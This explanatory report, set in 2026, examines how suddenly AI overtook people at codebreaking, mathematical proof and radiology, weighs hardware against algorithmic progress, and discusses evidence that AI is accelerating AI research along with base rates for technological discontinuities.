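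Better models explain part of this. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* found the older GPT-5.2 good enough for most tasks on encrypted postcards, but these typically used simple ciphers. A tester at Vals AI, which evaluates models, spent months trying to solve one important cipher with various frontier models. None produced a verified solution until Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did. In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, the blogger prinz (2026) describes a success with a harder system, in which the German army replaced each letter with a pair drawn from A, D, F, G, V and X.

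Neglect also partly explains why the ciphers on the list were solved so quickly. Church points out that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers go unexamined for years. A cipher can remain unsolved for two centuries because few people have tried it, so its age is a poor measure of its difficulty. The rapid solutions reflect a sudden increase in readily available effort as well as in skill.

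Codebreaking has clearly reached the first stage of obsolescence, at which machines beat typical experts, and probably the second for many kinds of cipher. People still choose the ciphers and confirm the solutions, as Tomokiyo did for Church. Tomokiyo expects some tough problems to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. One codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Most of the people affected are hobbyists, so the main loss has been the satisfaction of being first.

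### What mathematicians still do

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work AI will take over. Tao has described a future of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide complex problems among themselves. People would keep the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes. Buckmaster compared the events of 2026 to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. He thinks they call into question how mathematicians train students, assign credit and decide which problems deserve a person's attention. Martínez-Zoroa had found AI a poor fit for his way of working, but told Quanta Magazine, "I'll have to adapt, clearly."

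Tao also worries that an AI proof nobody understands may end work on a problem like Navier–Stokes without supplying the ideas mathematicians develop along the way, which are largely why they value the problem. After OpenAI's announcement, he warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumor could set thousands of AI agents on their problem. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, criticized AI companies in an open letter on September 11 for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding (Voss, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, 2026).

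AI has passed the first stage of obsolescence at proving clearly stated theorems. It has also solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is good evidence that it has reached the second stage on many problems. But OpenAI's model made progress on only 9% of the problems it tried in October, and nobody has measured how well the best mathematicians would do on the same problems in the same time.

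Whether human help still improves the results depends on the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that almost all of the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt, which left people little opportunity to help find the proofs. For Navier–Stokes, people chose which problem to pursue, moved agents between problems and had ideas passed between groups. No one has tested whether the agents would have succeeded without this help.

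The fourth stage, when nobody employs people for the task, is much further away because mathematicians do more than prove theorems. They teach, decide which questions matter, check that formal statements mean what they should, and turn machine proofs into arguments other people can use. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has created more of this last kind of work, which Tao expects to take some time.

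## Radiology: test scores and employment

AI overtook mathematicians too recently to show what will happen to their jobs, but we have ten years of evidence from radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a co-creator of AlexNet, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

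Gans separates Hinton's forecast about how well programs would read scans from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once programs read scans better. According to The Decoder, Hinton later told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

### How a network reached "radiologist level"

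A year after Hinton's talk, his forecast seemed to be coming true for one disease. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that a 121-layer convolutional network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practicing radiologists. They started with a version trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on almost 100,000 X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports.

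For the test, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labeled 420 X-rays. Nobody knew for certain which patients had pneumonia, so the researchers compared each reader's labels with those of every other reader, counting the network as a reader too. They measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the network finds pneumonia in 50 images, a radiologist finds it in 40, and both find it in 20. Measured against the radiologist's labels, the network's precision is 20/50 = 0.4, its recall is 20/40 = 0.5, and its F1 score is 0.44. The real scores were about this low. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, but the best radiologist scored 0.442.

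CheXNet therefore agreed with the other readers better than three of the four radiologists did, but the other readers could be wrong. A radiologist who correctly spotted pneumonia that everyone else had missed would have lost points. The readers also saw only a front view and had no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

We can't say whether CheXNet was a discontinuity, because the collection of X-rays had only just appeared. Progress on it was fast, as measured by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1). In 2017 the best published AUC for pneumonia on this collection rose from 0.633 to 0.713, and then to 0.768 with CheXNet.

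### Why scores fell at other hospitals

A network can get a high score by recognizing the hospital instead of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with CheXNet's design on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

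Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, but 20% of the other images did. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image would get an AUC of 0.861. Networks can do this because X-rays contain traces of where they were taken, such as the labels that mark left and right. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sources.

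They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from its training sources. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on new images from its training sources but not on images from Indiana.

Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore occurred because the first score was inflated. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. But some of the loss at new hospitals was real. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 on NIH images, although the two sources also used different methods to label their X-rays.

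### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Much stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of AI in breast screening. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

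Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the cancers found and the workload. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after screening had missed them and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their number:

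| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened while doing 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. Screening caught 338 of the 420 known cancers with AI support (a sensitivity of 80.5%) and 262 of the 355 without it (73.8%).

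The result for interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumors, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but others may never have caused harm, in which case treating them did no good. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the benefit looks real, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the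 trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI shows that a program can do most of the second reader's work, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the program can work alone.

### Radiologists' jobs in 2026

Ten years after Hinton's advice, there are more radiologists, and employers want still more. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports that 37,482 radiologists were enrolled in 2023 to treat patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Researchers at the Neiman Institute, which studies radiology policy, expect 47,119 by 2055 even if the number of training places stays the same. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years.

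Pay has risen too. According to a survey by the medical website Medscape, US radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruiting site counted 7,469 openings in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days, though neither this count nor the pay survey is an official statistic.

British data are more complete, because every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) answers an annual survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time permanent consultant radiologists, 4.3% more than a year earlier. The College estimates that the NHS needs another 2,313, a shortfall of 32%. That estimate depends on the College's own standard of safe care, and the College represents radiologists and campaigns for more training places. The shortfall also differs from the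 number of vacancies, since 38% of departments had a hiring freeze during the year. But young doctors clearly did not take Hinton's advice, since the number of applicants for each British training place rose from about 4 in 2013 to 11 in 2025.

Companies have brought many AI products to market. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the US regulator's list in September 2026, of which 76%, or over 1,200, are for radiology. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reported 1,039 radiology products after the December 2025 update. Authorization allows a company to sell a product, but it doesn't mean that hospitals use it or that it can work without a doctor.

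In Britain, 75% of departments use some form of AI. Among those that use it to help interpret images, most saw no change in their workload, while 13% told the College that AI had reduced it and 15% that AI had increased it.

### Why better reading has not displaced radiologists

Reading scans is only part of the job. British consultants spend 48% of their time reading scans and writing reports, including while they supervise trainees. They spend another 16% on meetings where specialists discuss patients and 10% on advising other doctors and checking their requests for scans. Many also carry out procedures such as biopsies. If reporting takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times as fast, the time needed for the same number of patients falls to:

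(1 − s) + s / k

With s = 0.48 and k = 2, this is 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76 of the original time. The same radiologists could then handle 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as many patients, assuming their other tasks grow in proportion. Eliminating a 32% shortfall would require them to handle 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times as many. So even if AI doubled the speed of all reporting, the College would still find a shortage. If reporting took no time, each radiologist could handle slightly less than twice as many patients.

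Few of today's products come close to doubling the speed of reporting. Curtis Langlotz, a co-author of the CheXNet paper, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs that mark possible disease can slow radiologists down by giving them something extra to check. The problem is worst when disease is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a program that catches 95% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients will give radiologists nine or ten real cases and 99 false ones to check.

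Tools that take over a whole task save more time. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a program she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Only 11% of British departments use AI to draft reports, but 24% of those say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI.

Payment rules also keep a doctor involved. Medicare pays for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, has the same rule. A hospital that bought a perfect program would still have to pay a physician to check each result, or give up the fee. It is also unclear who would be liable if a program working alone missed a cancer.

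These rules exist partly because a missed tumor can kill a patient, and one faulty program can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it. Having a doctor check the program's output reduces this risk less than one might hope. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy dropped sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In a colonoscopy study, after doctors began using AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only two periods, so other changes may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, relying on AI could weaken the skills doctors need to catch its errors. Kay Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

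Cheaper and faster imaging can lead doctors to order more scans. If AI halved the time needed to read a scan but the number of scans doubled, radiologists would spend as many hours reading as before. US caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growth to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and quicker. Among British departments that use AI to speed up scanning, more say it has increased their workload than say it has reduced it, possibly because faster scanners produce more images to read. AI can also create demand by finding patients who might benefit from another scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which women with normal mammograms qualified for an additional MRI if their AI risk score was in the top 6.9%.

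Nobody has measured how much of the growth in scans comes from AI, but much of it clearly has other causes, such as aging populations and medical guidelines that call for more scans. The number of CT scans ordered by English emergency departments doubled in seven years, while attendance per person stayed about the same. Fear of lawsuits seems to matter too. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* reports that US states that reduced doctors' malpractice risk had less imaging. Whatever the cause, rising demand absorbs gains in efficiency. Complex scans in Britain increased by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, a rate that would use up the 32% gain from doubling the speed of reporting in about five years.

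### Could the delay end quickly?

Some of these obstacles are rules, which governments and insurers can change much faster than hospitals can train doctors. On this view, radiology has something like a hardware overhang. The programs may already be good enough to do many readings without a radiologist, and employment could fall soon after the rules allow this.

In MASAI's AI group, radiologists did about 8,200 more readings than there were women, so roughly 15% of the examinations had a second reader. If regulators let the program clear all the other examinations by itself, the number of readings would fall from 61,248 to about 16,000, or 85% below ordinary double reading.

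The trial does not show that this would be safe. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a similar scoring program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. If the newer version had cleared everything below the top score, it would have missed the other 6.5%. But it also gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. A system in which radiologists read only the high-scoring images might therefore find more cancers overall, if they could recognize the ones that people had previously overlooked.

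In a related field, a program has already passed a trial without a specialist checking its results. Sánchez describes how it examined images from 900 people with diabetes for signs of eye disease. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, enough to meet the targets agreed with the US regulator. But it looked for only one disease in one kind of image, whereas a radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong.

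The changes in radiology in 2026 look more gradual. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that still employ radiologists and claim to make them more efficient and, in some cases, to improve diagnosis. But many in the profession doubt that the shortage of radiologists can last for 30 years. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, Eric Christensen, who led the Neiman Institute's projections, calls such criticism "fair" and says nobody knows how AI may change things.

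If the rules changed, radiologists who perform procedures or advise other doctors would keep much of their work. Those who read scans remotely for outside companies are probably the most exposed. In Britain, 654 consultants now do most of their work for such companies, about a tenth of the profession and more than twice as many as five years ago.

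## How much came from hardware and how much from algorithms

A program's abilities depend on its computing power, algorithms and data. In chess, Go, image recognition and mathematics, at least two of these improved at the same time, so the results alone don't show how much each contributed. Researchers separate their effects with experiments or statistical models.

### Two ways to separate them

The experiment is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, as Hippke did with Stockfish and other chess programs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for SAT solvers, programs that try to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per formula.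 The best solver in each group solved this many of the 200 formulas:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 73 | 93 |
| New solvers | 106 | 195 |

The new computer alone adds 20 formulas and the new software alone adds 33, but together they add 122. More than half of the total gain therefore appears only when both improve, and there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. One common rule, the Shapley value, averages each one's contribution over the two possible orders of improvement. Hardware adds 20 formulas if it improves first and 89 if second, an average of 54.5. Software's average is 67.5, or 55% of the total gain. A different set of formulas could change these shares. Fichte and colleagues avoided very large formulas, which the old computer could not have handled, and the new solvers on the new computer had almost no room left to improve.

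Experiments like this are impractical for the largest neural networks, because nobody wants to spend millions of dollars training an outdated design. Researchers instead fit a model in which performance depends on a product:

effective computing = efficiency × computing

If a new method needs 10 units of computing to do what an old one did with 40, it is four times as efficient. In practice, researchers estimate how performance rises with computing across many systems and attribute the remaining improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labor and capital don't explain. The remainder can also include the effects of better data and anything else the estimate leaves out.

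### Estimates since 2013

In 2013 Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware in six areas: SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling problems, and machine learning. Algorithms therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the combined progress. For games, Grace estimated the effect of better hardware and credited software with the rest.

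Grace warned that such estimates are probably optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast. SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions, but much faster in surveys that chose their problems afterwards. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's overall estimate "with low confidence" and notes that it leaves out developments after 2013.

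Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computing it took to train a network to a fixed level of performance. By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing than in 2012. Moore's law, a doubling of chip performance about every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The 44-fold figure counts AlexNet's full training run, but AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after two-thirds of it. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

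This method can't measure progress that makes something possible for the first time. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an earlier game-playing network, simply scaled up, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo to play Go as well. Nobody ran that experiment, so efficiency trends don't include the gain.

Later estimates are higher. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide progress on ImageNet and found that algorithms had mattered about as much as additional computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms doubled effective computing every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared later models with two generations of Meta's LLaMA models and found even faster gains. As yearly rates, the estimates are:

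| Estimate | Task | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | Chips | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2.5 times | 9 months (range 4 to 25) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 2.7 times | 8.4 months (range 4.5 to 14.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language | 4 to 8 times | 4 to 6 months |

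Developers also bought far more hardware, so these figures don't show that algorithms matter more than hardware. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the computing behind the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for a factor of only about 8 over six years. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from higher spending and running many more chips in parallel. Algorithms became about 25 times as efficient in the same period. That is about 3 doublings from better chips, 5 from better algorithms and 15 from higher spending and parallel computing.

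*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that computing power contributed most to the performance of the top language models. The computing power used to train them rose nearly 5,000-fold, and the share of their performance that scale explains grew from 77% to 88%. Methods that all developers share and those that individual companies keep secret contributed modestly to these models' performance.

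### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number that applies to large and small systems alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that for language models the number differs with size. They were trying to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance.

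Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, including the change from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data and other methods the researchers did not test raised the total to only 76.

They found much larger gains when they trained bigger models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating these trends gives a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017. At the scale of 2023, these three changes account for most of the progress:

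| Change | Saving in computing |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All three together | about 3,360 times |

The total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1 times a year. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, but it may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting a statistical bias could cut that estimate about tenfold. Their own figure is also uncertain, because their largest transformer had only 29 million adjustable numbers. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but not LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might close part of the gap with transformers.

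If the extrapolation is roughly right, one invention became more valuable every year because people ran it with more computing power. Someone measuring efficiency over time would see steady algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. As models grow, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured progress against the transformer is zero.

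How much of the gain came from algorithms therefore depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for a small model, algorithms may have produced only about a 20-fold gain over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. For developers with the most computing power, published methods increased efficiency by a factor of thousands.

### How steady hardware growth can change the leader suddenly

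An algorithm may even be worse than its rival on small computers and better on large ones. Suppose that an old method has an error rate of 50%, which falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computing. A new method starts at 90%, but its error rate falls by two-fifths each time. If affordable computing grows tenfold every five years, these (invented) methods compare as follows:

| Year | Computing | Old method's error rate | New method's error rate |
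|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 54% |
| 10 | 100 | 32% | 32.4% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 25.6% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 20.5% | 11.7% |

For ten years the new method looks like a worse choice than the old one, but soon afterwards it takes a permanent lead. This happens without any sudden change in the hardware or any change to either algorithm. The old method would need about 17 times as much computing to match the new one in year 15, and about 330 times as much in year 20.

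When the new method overtakes the old one, the two are equally good, so the best available error rate starts to fall faster but does not jump. It jumps only if people are late to try the new method, and the size of the jump depends on how long this hardware overhang lasts. If nobody tries the new method until year 15, the best error rate suddenly falls from 25.6% to 19.4%, about six years of progress at the old rate. If nobody tries it until year 20, the fall equals almost 13 years of progress and passes AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

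Real algorithms do change rank like this. In tests by Fichte and colleagues, the old solver Grasp solved 73 formulas on the 1999 computer, while the slightly newer siege solved 37. On the 2019 computer, siege solved 93 and Grasp 76. Among the new solvers, MapleSat19 was the worst on the old machine and the best on the new one.

This also makes promising algorithms hard to recognize, because a researcher who tests ideas on small models may reject the one that would work best at full size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing would therefore slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use.

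### What changed in each case

The main cases differ in which input changed most and in how long the central idea had been waiting. These figures are approximate, and they are not all the same kind of quantity:

| Case | Main change | Size of the change | Age of the idea | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Special chess chips | 480 chips, together about 100 times as fast as one | 40 years, with steady gains throughout | High, for a custom supercomputer |
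| Monte Carlo tree search in Go, 2006 to 2008 | Search method and Go patterns | Patterns worth about 32 times the computing on a small board | 13 years, with fast enough PCs for about 3 | Little change |
| Neural networks on GPUs, 2010 to 2012 | Hardware, then data and training methods | 10 to 70 times the speed of a CPU | Over 20 years, with suitable GPUs for 2 or 3 | Low; AlexNet used two gaming cards |
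| AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017 | Networks that choose moves and judge positions | 6 to 9 stones in under four years | 3 years after AlexNet | A team about 10 times as large as Darkforest's |
| Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | Better models and many agents | At least 6,500 times the tokens of a typical October result | About 9 years after AlphaGo Zero learned without human games | Several million dollars for one problem |
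| Pneumonia on X-rays, 2017 | Labeled data | Almost 100,000 training images | 5 years after AlexNet | Unknown |

The age of an idea is a poor guide to the size of the jump it will produce. More than 20 years passed before neural networks made their jump, but only the last two or three were a clear hardware overhang, and the overhang in Go was similarly short. In the invented example, even a five-year delay produced a jump of only six years, so it makes sense that neither Monte Carlo tree search nor AlexNet clearly produced a ten-year jump.

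AlphaGo and the Navier–Stokes proof depended more on spending. Such jumps are hard to forecast from trends in chips or algorithms because they depend on when a rich company becomes interested.

### Has a modest hardware gain ever been enough?

No modest hardware gain, meaning tenfold or less, was enough by itself to produce a ten-year discontinuity in any of these cases. Ordinary progress delivers a tenfold gain in five to seven years.

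The 2010 digit-recognition experiments are the cleanest test of hardware's effect. Even with a 40-fold speed-up, the record was slightly behind the existing trend. The Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold increase in speed equaled only four years of progress in chess.

AlphaGo is the best counterexample. A second GPU raised its rating by 557 points, equivalent to between one and a half and three stones, or up to three years of progress at the long-run rate for Go programs. But the second GPU helped this much only because a single GPU could not run AlphaGo's new networks fast enough. Doubling the hardware of an older Go program improved it far less.

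A modest gain can still decide when a famous event happens. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point, and a somewhat slower machine might have lost. IBM would then probably have won a year or two later, and the underlying trend would have been just as steady.

### Is AI speeding up the search for algorithms?

So far, people have found most new algorithms by thinking of ideas and testing them. AI could speed this up by doing part of the work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for signs of such a speedup at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

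The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). The company therefore made almost two years of progress in one year, which is a discontinuity of about one year.

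METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. This is consistent with the finding that scale explains most of the performance of top models. If computing grew at much the same rate in both periods, it could account for most of the progress in each without explaining why progress accelerated. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

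If training computing keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reaches this conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* from the same product of efficiency and computing. If algorithms and computing each contribute one doubling a year, overall progress is two doublings a year. To raise that to four while computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as computing, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

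The effect on researchers must be larger still, because they also need computing to test their ideas. If research work and computing for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so tripling progress without more computing takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find and makes an uncertain estimate of ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

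But Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. This is separate from the computing used to train the final models, which METR considered. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research work)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

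If both inputs double, progress also doubles, and computing accounts for 45% of the gain. Assuming that Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with AI's help, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half instead of at 80%.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate from the public evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of the tests, and most of the tests have clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

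Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. A new training method may therefore have nearly doubled the pace of progress before AI did much of the research. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth.

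Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A more direct test would fix the hardware and let AI search for better methods. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, works this way. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In METR's earlier tests, AI agents often beat people on simple tasks with small budgets but fell behind on harder tasks with larger budgets.

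Even if AI finds algorithms faster, developers may need more computing to benefit from them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing for experiments would hold research back. But if much of the progress comes from algorithms that work only at large scale, he expects progress to slow when training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that even if automated research suddenly produced much better algorithms, developers wouldn't get the full benefit until they had enough computing to run them.

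## How common such jumps are and what forecasters infer

AI research seems to be speeding up, but none of the AI cases so far clearly contains a single jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. Such jumps have happened in other technologies. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, and counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of a century or more. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one.

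Many of these jumps are doubtful because the earlier data are poor. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be clear departures from an established trend. Of those 20, 14 equaled a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures.

AI Impacts treats its totals as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump, because it deliberately looked for jumps. Its researchers started with inventions known for appearing suddenly, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for more suggestions. They then chose measures on which those inventions might stand out. A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps. The researchers also followed some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, but this opposite bias is smaller.

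Even in this sample, a trend had a robust jump of a century or more only about once in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 20 years is about 2%. But for many of those thousand years, hardly anyone was setting records. Jumps of this size made up 1.4% of all new records in the survey. A field that sets 13 records in two years, as AI recently has on one index, would then have a 17% chance of such a jump in that time. The base rate is therefore low for most technologies but hard to turn into a probability for AI.

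### What the jumpy cases had in common

The kind of measure made a large difference:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
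| All others | Price of books | 8 | 1 | 1 |

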